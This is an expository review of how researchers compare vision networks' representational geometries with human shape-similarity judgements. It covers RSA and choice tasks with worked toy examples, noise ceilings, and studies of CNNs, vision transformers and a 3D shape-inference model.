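# Do neural networks and people see the same shapes as similar? Comparing network representations with human similarity judgements

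## How a network's similarities and a person's are measured and compared

A vision network is a computer program that takes an image as a grid of pixel values and processes it through a series of layers, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output. Engineers usually train such a network to name the object in a photograph, adjusting millions of internal settings until it produces the right name most of the time. Training doesn't specify which objects resemble one another, but the network still orders pairs of images by similarity, because some pairs produce nearly the same numbers inside it and others produce very different ones.

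People can also rank objects by how similar their shapes are. Someone shown a teapot can say at once whether a watering can or a brick is closer to it in shape. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists compare people's rankings with a network's to find out whether a network that recognises objects is a good model of how people see them. This work is part of a wider field, the study of representational alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines as the extent to which the internal representations of two information-processing systems agree. Researchers disagree about how well networks and people match on shape, and a good part of the disagreement comes from how they measure the match.

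### From an image to a table of distances

When a network processes an image, each unit in a layer outputs a single number, its activation value. These values, listed in a fixed order, are the layer's representation of the image. The list is usually long. A layer that applies 512 filters at each of 14 × 14 positions outputs 100,352 values in a three-dimensional block, which researchers first flatten into one list. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment*, which compares network layers with brain scans, describes this step for 50 natural photographs, 40 artificial shapes and 10 letters, with one list per image per layer.

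A list of numbers can be used as the coordinates of a point. Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, and three locate a point in a room. A list of 100,352 numbers locates a point in a space that nobody can picture, but distance there works as it does on paper. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) treat brain regions the same way, with one dimension for each neuron and one point for each object the person sees.

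A toy case makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose a layer has only two units, and four objects A, B, C and D produce these activations:

- A: (0, 0)
- B: (1, 0)
- C: (4, 0)
- D: (4, 2)

Pythagoras gives the distance between any two of them. A and B are 1 apart. A and D differ by 4 on the first unit and by 2 on the second, so they are √(16 + 4) ≈ 4.47 apart. The distances for all the pairs go into a table:

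| Network | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.47 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.61 |
| **C** | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **D** | 4.47 | 3.61 | 2 | 0 |

This is a dissimilarity matrix. The diagonal holds zeros because nothing differs from itself, and the lower half mirrors the upper, so four objects need only six values (*n* objects need *n*(*n* − 1)/2). Straight-line distance is one way to fill the table, but many studies use one minus the correlation between the two lists, and the choice can change the result. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, prefer the word "dissimilarity" to "distance" because some measures, which correct for noise in brain recordings, can be negative, which a true distance can't be.

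The arrangement of points that these distances describe is called the representational geometry. The matrix records only this arrangement, so adding 10 to the first unit's activation for every object, or rotating the whole configuration by 30 degrees, changes the points' coordinates but not the matrix.

### Second-order isomorphism

That loss of information is deliberate, and the reason for it predates the networks. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar in shape pairs drawn from 15 US states are. People saw the outlines in one condition and had to imagine them in the other. Shepard and Chipman then used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances between them match the judged dissimilarities as closely as possible. The two maps were very similar, different people's judgements agreed well, and states with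 similar elongation and outline were close together.

Shepard and Chipman drew a general point from this. It is a mistake to look for a resemblance between an object and whatever stands for it in the head, since the internal representation of a square has no need to be square. What one can reasonably expect is that it will be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. The match to look for is between two sets of relations, those among the objects and those among their representations. They named it second-order isomorphism. ("Isomorphism" means sameness of structure, and "second-order" signals that the structure lies in relations between items and not in the items.)

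Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, brought the idea to neuroscience, where it solved a practical problem. A brain scanner records activity in voxels, which are small cubes of tissue, while a network has units, and there is no known way to match each unit to a voxel. The same problem arises when comparing two people's brains, or a person's brain with a monkey's. Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed comparing dissimilarity matrices instead of activity patterns. A matrix for four objects has four rows and four columns whether it came from two units or 100,352, so any two systems that have responded to the same objects can be compared.

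A person who rates pairs of objects reports only how the objects relate to each other. The ratings contain no coordinates that could be matched to a network's units, so the network and the person have to be compared through their similarities.

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher shows the same items to a network and a person and records the responses, turns each set of responses into a dissimilarity matrix, and correlates the matrices. A fuller analysis also tests which of several networks matches the person best and whether the differences between networks could be due to chance. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) point out in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that the researcher has to choose the distance measure and the type of correlation, among other things.

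### Getting similarities out of people

The simplest way to measure human similarity judgements is to present two objects and ask people to rate how similar they are. The wording of the question matters because objects can be alike in more than one respect. In *Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex*, 48 people rated pairs drawn from 21 man-made objects twice, once for similarity of shape and once for conceptual association. A coin and a plate would score high on shape and low on association, while a hammer and a nail would do the opposite. The objects were presented as Italian words rather than pictures, and 16 of the raters had been blind from early in life, so people can judge shape without sight. A network that takes pictures as input has no equivalent of that condition.

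Rating every pair takes much more work as objects are added, since 21 objects make 210 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Alternatively, people can drag pictures around a screen until similar ones sit close together, so that one arrangement of ten objects yields 45 distances. Two dimensions may not capture all the similarities people see, so experimenters collect many arrangements of different subsets, rescale them to fit one another and average them.

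Two other tasks don't use rating scales. In a two-probe choice, the person sees a target and two other objects, the probes, and picks the probe more like the target. In an odd-one-out choice, the person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Neither task depends on what somebody means by "6 out of 10", which helps when hundreds of strangers take part online. However, each answer carries little information, and the number of possible trials grows quickly with the number of objects. With 21 objects, there are 1,330 possible odd-one-out trials and 3,990 possible two-probe trials. Few studies run them all. Researchers either sample trials, fit coordinates that predict the answers and use those coordinates to fill in a complete matrix, or they skip the matrix and score the network on the trials themselves.

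Similarity can also be measured without asking people to judge it. *Respects for Similarity*, a psychological review, separates direct judgements from indirect evidence such as confusion errors, because people should mistake one thing for another more often the more alike the two are. *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain* uses the response times and errors of 330 online participants to build a matrix of how similar 11 geometric figures are to one another. When the researchers mapped the figures, squares and rectangles fell at one end, rhombuses and parallelograms in the middle, and the less regular figures at the other end. They compared the human matrix with the matrices that two models of shape processing predict.

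For the toy case, suppose a group of people rate the same four objects for difference in shape, with higher numbers meaning less alike, and their average ratings are these:

| People | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| **B** | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| **C** | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **D** | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

### Correlating the two matrices

The network's distances run from 1 to 4.47 and the ratings from 1 to 8. The rating need not double when the network's distance doubles, and it would be odd to penalise the network for this. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) therefore recommend in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that a model should in general have to predict only the rank order of the dissimilarities. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, which replaces each value by its rank and then correlates the ranks. *The topology of representational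 geometry* describes it as common practice in brain imaging.

For the four objects it takes six rows:

| Pair | Network distance | Network rank | Human rating | Human rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| CD | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BC | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| BD | 3.61 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AC | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| AD | 4.47 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

When no ranks are tied, Spearman's correlation is

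$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference in rank and *m* the number of pairs. The squared differences add up to 4 and *m* is 6, so ρ = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89. A score of 1 would mean the same order throughout, and a score near 0 no relation. Squaring every distance in the network's matrix would leave the 0.89 untouched, because it wouldn't change the order.

The network's similarities differ from people's in two ways. The closest pair is A and B in the network, but C and D for people. B is also closer to C than to D in the network, but closer to D for people.

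A correlation of 0.89 is weak evidence when it comes from only four objects. A standard check is to shuffle the names of the objects in one of the matrices, recompute the correlation, and count how often it is at least as high as the original. Four objects can be named in 24 ways. Two of these reach 0.89, the true one and the one that swaps C with D, so a match this good occurs by chance one time in twelve. Nili and colleagues put the minimum for this test at seven items, since six allow only 720 orders, and they set their own software to require twenty.

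### Predicting choices

The other way to compare skips the correlation and asks whether the network's distances predict what people pick. A network in such a test doesn't choose anything, of course. The researcher looks up the two distances from the target and credits the network with the nearer probe. For an odd-one-out trial the researcher finds the closest pair among the three and credits the network with the object left over. (With three objects, that is always the one with the largest total distance to the other two.)

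Each of the four objects can be the target, with three possible pairs of probes, which makes 12 two-probe trials. Suppose that people choose in line with their ratings:

| Target | Probes | Network's pick (distances) | People's pick (ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or C | B (1 against 4) | B (2 against 7) |
| A | B or D | B (1 against 4.47) | B (2 against 8) |
| A | C or D | C (4 against 4.47) | C (7 against 8) |
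| B | A or C | A (1 against 3) | A (2 against 6) |
| B | A or D | A (1 against 3.61) | A (2 against 5) |
| **B** | **C or D** | **C (3 against 3.61)** | **D (5 against 6)** |
| C | A or B | B (3 against 4) | B (6 against 7) |
| C | A or D | D (2 against 4) | D (1 against 7) |
| C | B or D | D (2 against 3) | D (1 against 6) |
| D | A or B | B (3.61 against 4.47) | B (5 against 8) |
| D | A or C | C (2 against 4.47) | C (1 against 8) |
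| D | B or C | C (2 against 3.61) | C (1 against 5) |

Eleven of the twelve agree, or 92 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

Both calculations use the same six distances without adjusting them to human data, so both are unfitted comparisons (many papers write "zero-shot"). But the two-probe trials miss one of the two disagreements between the network and the people, which is over whether AB or CD is the closest pair. Each trial compares two distances from the same target, and AB and CD have no object in common. The six distances can be compared two at a time in 15 ways. Twelve of these are the twelve trials, and the other three (AB with CD, AC with BD, AD with BC) affect only the correlation.

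If people had rated BC at 5 and BD at 6 instead of the reverse, the network would match all 12 choices, but the correlation would be only 0.94. If they had kept BC at 6 and BD at 5 but swapped their ratings for AB and CD, the correlation would also be 0.94, but the network would still match only 11 of the 12 choices. So matching every choice doesn't imply a perfect correlation, and the same correlation can occur with different numbers of matching choices.

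The odd-one-out task is even less sensitive to disagreement, at least in this example. Four objects make four triplets, and the network picks the same odd one out as people in all four. In the triplet of B, C and D, both treat C and D as the closest pair, so their disagreement over whether B is nearer to C or to D doesn't affect the score. The same network and group of people have now produced scores of 0.89, 92 per cent and 100 per cent, where guessing would have produced about 0, 50 per cent and 33 per cent. Anyone comparing results across studies needs to know which task produced each figure.

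Correlating matrices tests whether the whole ordering of distances agrees, including how the distance between one pair of objects compares with the distance between an unrelated pair. A two-probe trial tests only which of two probes is nearer to a given target, but it lets the experimenter choose the comparison. One probe might have the target's outline and the other its surface texture, so that a single answer separates two hypotheses that a correlation over hundreds of ordinary photographs might not distinguish.

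### The noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, and the same person often answers differently on another day. No network can match all of these answers, so a raw score is hard to interpret without a noise ceiling, which is an estimate of the best score any model could be expected to reach.

Suppose 100 people do all 12 trials. On eleven trials, 90 people choose the majority answer, but on the trial with target B and probes C and D, only 60 choose D. A model that always chose the majority answer would match 87.5 per cent of the individual answers, and no model that gives one fixed answer per trial could do better. The toy network differs from the majority only on the hard trial, where it picks C, and it matches 85.8 per cent. That mistake lowers its score by less than two points because people were nearly evenly split on that trial.

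For matrices, Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling, and the best possible model should score somewhere between them. For the upper bound, they convert each person's dissimilarities to ranks, average the ranks over everyone to get a matrix at the centre of the group, and take that matrix's average correlation with the individual matrices. This estimate is too high because the average includes each person's own noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's. This estimate is too low because the other people are a limited sample, so their average is still noisy.

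If the best network scores below that band, researchers should look for a better network. If it reaches the band but the band is far below 1, the data are too noisy to reveal any remaining faults in the network, and the experiment needs improving. The ceiling applies only to scores computed in the same way. The 0.89 above came from group averages, which remove much of the individual noise, so it shouldn't be compared with a ceiling for single people. Some studies also do a different kind of averaging, over objects, by merging the items in each category before computing correlations.

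### The shape of objects and the geometry of a representation

A representational geometry describes how far apart a set of points lie, not the shape of an object, such as a teapot's rounded body, spout and handle. Every layer has such a geometry, whatever its units respond to. A layer that responded only to colour would still give a dissimilarity matrix for 21 household objects, and if the round objects happened to be red and the long ones blue, that matrix might correlate rather well with people's ratings of shape. Nothing in the toy case shows that either of the two units responds to outlines.

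There is also no single correct measure of how much two objects differ in shape against which to judge both people and networks. *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity* notes that a shape can be described in many ways, each with strengths and weaknesses, and reports that a model combining many such descriptions predicts human judgements of shape well and captures subtleties that pixel-by-pixel comparison misses. Some experimenters avoid the problem by generating the objects from a few numerical settings, so that they know in advance how the objects are related. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe an experiment of this kind by Op de Beeck and colleagues with monkeys, in which the settings were smoothly reflected both in the activity of neurons in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, and in the animals' own judgements. The same objects could therefore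 be arranged by their settings, by the neurons' responses and by the animals' behaviour. Photographs of real things have no such settings, so the experimenter has to secure the link to shape by other means, through the instructions to the people or the choice of pictures.

Researchers who have compared networks with people on object shape hold four views. One is that training a network to recognise objects is enough to make the distances between its representations follow human judgements of shape. Another is that people compare the three-dimensional parts of objects or their global shape (the overall outline and arrangement of the parts), while networks compare the flat image or its local edges and textures. A third is that networks already contain the features people rely on but in the wrong proportions, so reweighting those features brings the distances into line with human judgements.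 Finally, Dujmović and colleagues hold that even a high similarity score is little evidence of a shared mechanism, because two systems that respond to completely different features of the images can still have highly correlated geometries.

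## The case that recognition training produces human-like shape similarity

Some researchers hold that a network trained only to name objects learns to group shapes as people do, because shape is useful for naming objects. Photographs of violins differ in colour, lighting and background, but the violins have much the same shape, so a network can label them more accurately by using features of that shape. If this is right, the distances between objects in a trained network's representations should match human judgements of shape similarity without any adjustment, even for objects that look nothing like the training photographs.

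Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested this on CaffeNet, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, networks with 8, 19 and 22 layers. All three had learned to name objects from about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a labelled collection. The researchers compared them with two groups of simpler models. The first group was five "shallow" models, which process an image in a single step with hand-built features. One just lists the pixel values, and another, GaborJet, measures how strongly edges of various orientations and sizes appear at each point on a grid. The second group was three versions of HMAX, once known as the standard model of vision, which has at most four layers and much weaker training.

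### Naming objects from silhouettes

A network that has learned about shape should be able to recognise an object from its shape alone. Kubilius and colleagues tested this with drawings of 61 everyday objects, each prepared in colour, in greyscale and as a solid black silhouette. Ten people per version saw each picture for a tenth of a second and picked a name from a list of 657, while the networks chose from 61 answers.

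On the colour drawings, the networks were right about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, and GoogLeNet, the best of them, did as well as people. Accuracy fell by about 15 per cent in greyscale and by a further 30 per cent for silhouettes. People also found silhouettes much harder, but still scored about 20 per cent higher than the networks. Chance accuracy was less than 2 per cent.

The networks also tended to succeed on the silhouettes that people find easy. Some of their mistakes were understandable given the shape, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, but others were not, such as "whistle" for a lion.

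These results don't measure similarity. A network might classify a silhouette correctly from one distinctive part of its outline, such as a pair of ears, even if the distances between its representations of whole objects bore little relation to people's similarity judgements.

### Nine shapes and 36 letters

Objects with similar shapes usually overlap in their pixels too, so a network could agree with people just by comparing pixels. Op de Beeck and two other psychologists had already designed nine unfamiliar objects to separate shape similarity from pixel similarity. Each object has a different combination of one of three overall proportions (tall, square or wide) and one of three kinds of surface feature. "Spikies" have sharp points, "smoothies" have rounded surfaces, and "cubies" have flat faces at right angles. The pixel differences between the objects depend mainly on their proportions,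 but the eight people who rated how similar the shapes were relied mainly on the features.

Nine objects make 36 pairs, of which nine share proportions, nine share features, and 18 share neither. If one dissimilarity matrix depended only on proportions and another only on features, their correlation would be −0.33, so a model that tracks pixels will do badly at predicting people's similarity judgements.

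Kubilius and colleagues computed a matrix for each model, using one minus the correlation between its outputs as the distance, and correlated it with both the pixel matrix and the human one. The shallow models agreed better with the pixels. Most of the deep networks agreed better with people. Within the networks, agreement with people rose gradually from layer to layer, while agreement with the pixels dropped abruptly near the top. In CaffeNet and VGG-19 the preference for perceived shape appeared only in the last few layers, which are "fully connected", meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. In GoogLeNet it was already clear earlier and was usually strongest in the last layer. (The advantage over HMAX is less certain. The paper gives it a *p*-value of 0.010 and later describes it as falling short of significance.)

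A larger set of shapes, designed without deciding in advance which features should matter, contained six letters from each of six invented fonts, one of them the alien alphabet from the cartoon *Futurama*. The letters are unreadable to anyone who hasn't learned them, but those in the same font share a style. Eight people arranged all 36 on a screen by similarity, which gives 630 pairs. The deep networks matched these arrangements better than the shallow models or HMAX did, and they reached the noise ceiling. The preference for perceived shape again emerged in the upper layers. GoogLeNet and the people both grouped the letters of one font, ULOG, but had trouble grouping the *Futurama* letters.

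The 630 pairs are better evidence than the 36 pairs from the nine objects, because pairs that share an object aren't independent. The result for the nine objects depends on whether nine points fall into three particular clusters. The features that defined "perceived shape" here, such as spikes, bulges and right-angled corners, are also largely local, while the overall proportions, which people mostly disregarded, are closer to global shape. A network that responded only to small pieces of contour could therefore group the spikies together. Local features may also explain the font result, since a font's style can lie in its strokes. Both experiments show that the networks' distances follow people's similarity judgements rather than pixel differences, but neither shows that the networks represent an object's overall outline.

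In another experiment, on 54 photographs of real objects, the networks' distances correlated with people's shape judgements at 0.3 to 0.4, but the simpler models also did well.

### Non-accidental properties

In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that people recognise an object by breaking it into simple solid parts, such as bricks, cylinders and cones, which he called geons. To tell geons apart from any angle, the visual system needs properties that are preserved when a solid object is projected onto the flat retina. A straight edge projects to a straight line, and a curved edge projects to a curve except from the few directions in which it is seen edge-on. A straight line in the image is therefore unlikely to be an accident of viewpoint, so whether an edge is straight or curved is called a non-accidental property. Whether two edges are parallel or converge is also a non-accidental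 property.

Metric properties, by contrast, such as how curved an edge is or the ratio of an object's length to its width, vary as the object turns. A right angle isn't a non-accidental property either, since it seldom projects to a right angle.

Biederman's theory predicts that people will notice a change in a non-accidental property more readily than an equally large metric change. Experiments have confirmed this in adults, in young children and in people from non-urban cultures. *Sensitivity to Nonaccidental Configurations of Two-Line Stimuli* (Kubilius, Sleurs and Wagemans, 2017) found that the effect doesn't require solid objects. People searching a display of line pairs spotted the odd pair faster when it differed in a non-accidental property.

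In their third experiment, Kubilius and colleagues used 22 triplets of geons, each with a base and two variants. If the base is a slightly bent cylinder, for example, one variant might be straight (a non-accidental change) and the other more bent (a metric change). Measured in pixels, the metric variant is at least as far from the base as the non-accidental one, and usually farther, yet people see the non-accidental variant as more different. A model scores a point on a triplet if its distance from the base is smaller for the metric variant.

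All three deep networks scored above chance, as did the oldest version of HMAX. The other HMAX versions and all the shallow models did not. The deep networks' early layers tracked pixel similarity and tended to get the answer wrong. Scores improved in later layers, reached 100 per cent in some, and dropped slightly at the output. Nobody had trained the networks on geons or specified which properties stay the same when the viewpoint changes.

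The test is limited because it scores the networks against people's general preference for non-accidental changes rather than their choices on each triplet, and people aren't perfect at it either. With 22 triplets, guessing would get 16 or more right about 3 per cent of the time, so the set is large enough to detect a general preference but too small to establish which properties produce it. The networks' mistakes tended to involve the main axis of the geon. They didn't treat a straight axis as very different from a curved one, although people are consistently sensitive to that difference.

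The general result has held up in newer networks. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2024) describe a similar comparison of 15 networks of six types in the March 2026 version of *MindSet*, a toolbox of image sets from 30 psychological experiments. They too found that the networks were more sensitive to non-accidental changes than to metric ones. However, their main figures come from whichever layer of each network showed the largest effect, and they warn that results often varied between layers and that some similarities to people broke down on closer analysis. The networks also lacked people's sensitivity to changes in the relations between an object's parts.

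That last failure affects how much can be concluded from the geon result. Biederman's theory has two components, a set of properties for telling parts apart and a description of how the parts fit together. Kubilius and colleagues claimed only that their networks are sensitive to the properties. If people show the same sensitivity with two lines, it need not involve parts.

### Trained and untrained networks

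The deep networks differ from HMAX in depth as well as training, so comparing the two can't show that training is responsible. A better control is an untrained copy of the same network, which has the same layers and connections, but whose weights (the adjustable settings) are random.

In *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018) ran this control on AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They used 64 flat white shapes on a black background. Sixteen were regular figures with at least one axis of symmetry. The other 48 were irregular, split equally among shapes with complex outlines, simple curved outlines and simple straight-edged outlines. The straight-edged shapes were copies of the curved ones with straight lines in place of the curves, so the two versions differ in a non-accidental property but overlap in most of their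 pixels.

An earlier experiment had recorded how 119 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys responded to these shapes. Kalfas and colleagues correlated the neurons' dissimilarity matrix with that of every network layer, across all 2,016 pairs of shapes. In the trained networks, the correlation peaked at about 0.6 in the deeper convolutional layers (before the fully connected layers), just below the noise ceiling. In the untrained networks, it was about 0.4 at the same depth. Training made no difference in the early layers, so any agreement between those layers and the neurons came from the architecture.

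In the earlier experiment, 23 people sorted printed copies of the shapes into groups, and the dissimilarity of two shapes was the number of people who put them in different groups. People were especially sensitive to the difference between the curved shapes and their straight-edged copies, more so than the monkeys' neurons. The final layers of the trained networks were also especially sensitive to this difference, and their correlation with the human data approached 1. No layer of the untrained networks showed a similar pattern.

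The correlation near 1 is not decisive, because Kalfas and colleagues had only five average human dissimilarities to compare with the network. Four were for the matched pairs within each group, and the fifth was for the curved shapes against their straight-edged copies. A network can score very highly by putting two of these averages well above the other three, however it represents the individual shapes. Kalfas and colleagues also suggest that the layers closest to the network's category labels may have matched people best because sorting things into groups is rather like classifying them. The neural comparison is much better evidence that training matters, but it measures similarity in monkeys' neurons rather than in people's judgements.

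Other work suggests that training explains some human-like effects and not others. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, restated findings about perception as comparisons between distances, which they could test in any network. Networks with random weights already had a "global advantage", in which the overall arrangement of a pattern counts for more than its details. Recognition training added other effects, such as confusing mirror images. Trained networks still lacked some effects, including those that depend on three-dimensional shape and on the natural parts of objects.

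### Represented or merely decodable

Researchers often test what a network has learned by training a classifier on one layer's activations. If the classifier can sort the images correctly, the information it needs is decodable from that layer. Kubilius and colleagues argue that this is weaker evidence than theirs, because decodable information can have almost no influence on the distances between activations.

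Suppose a layer has 100 units, of which 98 respond only to an object's proportions and two respond only to whether it is spiky or smooth. Each unit's activation changes by 1 when the property it responds to changes. Two spiky objects with different proportions are √98 ≈ 9.9 apart, while a spiky and a smooth object with the same proportions are only √2 ≈ 1.4 apart. A classifier can ignore the 98 units and separate spiky from smooth without a mistake, but the layer's geometry still groups the objects by proportions, which isn't how people group them.

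For example, a classifier can learn from GaborJet's output to sort the nine unfamiliar objects into spikies, smoothies and cubies, but the distances between GaborJet's outputs for those objects don't match human judgements of their similarity.

A classifier also learns from labels that the researcher supplies, so its success is partly due to those labels. Kubilius and colleagues make a similar point about studies that predict brain recordings from a weighted mixture of a network's units, since the recordings determine the weights. An unfitted comparison doesn't adjust the network's distances to human judgements, so if the distances follow the human ordering, the reason must lie in the network's architecture and training or in the choice of test items. The match is more surprising because the networks were trained to give photographs their correct labels. They had no examples of how similar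 people find two shapes, a question that has no correct answer.

This is a good argument for giving an unfitted match more weight than a decoding score. But a network can have a poor unfitted match and still contain the information, as the 100 units illustrate. A good match also doesn't show which features produced it, as with the spikies.

### From the early networks to vision transformers

Both studies used early networks. AlexNet dates from 2012, and the VGG networks and GoogLeNet from 2014. CaffeNet is a close copy of AlexNet, so the two studies cover only three families of network, all trained on the same collection of photographs. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) reported a less favourable result. It compared 14 networks with human brain scans and concluded that none fully captured how the brain represents artificial objects, whatever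 the network's architecture or training. Brain scans aren't similarity judgements, but the result is relevant because the earlier studies also relied on artificial objects.

Much recent work uses vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and let the representation of each patch draw on all the others. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether 25 of these networks use shape to separate an object (the figure) from its background (the ground). The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a patch's activations, to label each patch of a photograph as figure or ground. They then applied it, without retraining, to images in which random textures or plain colours filled both regions. The probe should have failed on these images if the networks relied on texture.

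For most networks, the probes still worked when the textures were replaced. They were right for 96 to 98 per cent of patches on ordinary photographs and 86 to 99 per cent with the textures replaced. A rule that uses only a patch's position in the frame was right for 80 per cent on ordinary photographs. Probes on untrained networks did much worse, so the ability comes from training.

Other test images each isolated one cue that influences what people see as figure. The table gives the percentage of patches that the probes labelled correctly for BEiT-3-L, the network that did best with replaced textures. The last column gives the best score for a simple rule based on a region's size or position.

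| Test images | Probe trained on photographs | Probe trained on the test's own kind of image | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with textures replaced | 98.6 | 99.7 | 94.4 |
| A shape with background on all sides | 98.6 | 99.9 | 72.1 |
| A convex region next to a concave one | 73.0 | 97.7 | 55.0 |
| Stripes with parallel edges | 63.5 | 91.8 | 62.7 |
| Columns with mirror symmetry | 50.1 | 80.2 | 52.3 |

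Comparing the two kinds of probe shows which information the network uses and which can merely be decoded. The difference is clearest for symmetry. A probe trained on symmetrical columns finds them 80 per cent of the time, so the information is present. But the probe trained on photographs does no better than guessing, so symmetry contributes little to how the network distinguishes object from background in ordinary scenes. Being surrounded contributes a great deal, and convexity falls in between.

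This is good evidence that current networks respond to shape and don't depend on texture alone. It bears only indirectly on similarity, because the study didn't test which shapes the networks represent as similar or compare the networks with people. It also complicates the claim about recognition training. Six of the 25 networks had learned only to name objects, and four of those six had the lowest scores with replaced textures, at 86 to 91 per cent. The other two scored 94 and 95. The remaining 19 scored between 93 and 99. Most of them had learned by methods that don't need category labels, such as filling in hidden parts of images or matching images to text. BEiT-3-L combined several of these methods and then had some recognition training. Networks can evidently learn to use shape from many kinds of training, and naming objects doesn't seem to be the most effective.

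## The case that people compare three-dimensional parts and networks compare images

Kubilius and colleagues tested networks on pictures that showed each object from a single viewpoint, but a solid object's outline changes with viewpoint. A mug looks different from the side and from above, yet someone judging its shape treats both pictures as the same mug. Erdogan and Jacobs (2016), in *A 3D shape inference model matches human visual object similarity judgments*, argue that training a network to name objects encourages it to extract three-dimensional shape only as far as this helps it tell categories apart. If so, the distances between its representations may depend on the two-dimensional image in cases where people judge similarity by the object's three-dimensional shape.

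### Objects built from blocks

To test this, they needed unfamiliar objects whose solid shape they knew exactly, so they generated objects with a shape grammar, a small set of rules for assembling parts. Each object starts as one rectangular block. The rules attach up to three more blocks to it, each on a randomly chosen face and with a random width, height and depth, and then apply again to each new block. The finished objects have three levels of blocks.

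The researchers made eight variations of each of ten base objects, for a total of 90 objects. They made each variation by resizing one block, adding one, removing one along with everything attached to it, or moving one, with its attachments, to another face of the block that carries it. They made each of these four changes once at the second level and once at the third. They then rendered one picture of each object, with the camera at a random angle around the vertical axis.

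Each trial was a two-probe choice in which the target was a base object and the probes were two of its variations, giving 280 possible trials. Forty-one people each did 100 trials online. Sixteen of these were catch trials, in which one probe was the target itself. These had a right answer, so the researchers could use them to detect people who were clicking at random. They dropped the data from the five people who got fewer than 85 per cent of the catch trials right.

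The remaining 36 people gave about 11 answers to each of the 280 trials. Erdogan and Jacobs counted how often each model agreed with the majority answer. But a majority of six to five means little, so they also scored the models on the 120 "high-confidence" trials, in which at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer.

### Scoring similarity by inferring a solid shape

Their own model contains a graphics program that can draw any block object from any camera angle. Given a picture, the model searches for a block object that would produce that picture when drawn. It scores the similarity of two pictures, *I*₁ and *I*₂, as follows.

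1. It proposes a block object *H* and a camera angle *θ* for *I*₁. Simpler objects start with a higher probability. The grammar has four equally likely rules and each block uses one of them, so every extra block makes an object at least four times less probable.
2. It draws *H* from angle *θ* and compares the drawing with *I*₁ pixel by pixel. The larger the squared difference, the less probable the proposal. Bayes' rule combines this with the starting probabilities:

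$$p(H,\theta \mid I_1) \propto p(I_1 \mid H,\theta)\,p(H)\,p(\theta)$$

3. It makes a random change, such as adding a block, resizing one or turning the camera, and tends to keep changes that raise this probability. It does this 200,000 times, ignores the first 50,000 steps, and keeps 15 samples from the rest. These are likely explanations of the picture.
4. It draws the sampled objects from other angles and compares the drawings with *I*₂. The score is the average probability of *I*₂ over the samples and the angles:

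$$p(I_2 \mid I_1) = \int p(I_2 \mid H,\theta)\,p(H \mid I_1)\,p(\theta)\,dH\,d\theta$$

5. It repeats the calculation with the two pictures swapped and averages the two scores. The probe with the higher average is the model's choice.

The average in step 4 depends mostly on the angle at which the two objects line up best. Suppose that drawings from four angles differ from *I*₂ by squared errors of 40, 10, 2 and 30, in units of the pixel noise that the model assumes. With Gaussian noise, the probabilities are proportional to *e*⁻²⁰, *e*⁻⁵, *e*⁻¹ and *e*⁻¹⁵. The third angle contributes 98 per cent of the total, so the model in effect turns one object until it matches the other.

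Erdogan and Jacobs set the model's only free parameter, the noise level, so that the search accepted about 20 per cent of its proposed changes. They did not fit it to people's choices. They also built an "ideal 3D observer", which is given the true solid shape of each object and finds the best-matching viewpoint. Its performance is the upper limit for a model that compares objects in this way.

They scored each layer of AlexNet and GoogLeNet separately, using straight-line distances. The table gives the percentage of trials on which each model agreed with the majority, using the best layer for the networks. Guessing would give 50%.

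| Model | All 280 trials | 120 high-confidence trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 58 | 62 |
| AlexNet | 62 | 73 |
| GoogLeNet | 64 | 68 |
| 3D shape inference | 72 | 87 |
| Ideal 3D observer | 76 | 87 |

The inference model did significantly better than both networks, even though the researchers could pick the best of 14 layers in AlexNet and 16 in GoogLeNet. The test treats the trials as independent, but they share ten targets and 90 pictures, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the *p*-values of 0.004 and below suggest. On the high-confidence trials, the inference model's lead over the better network grew from 8 points to 14, as one would expect if much of the disagreement on the other trials is noise.

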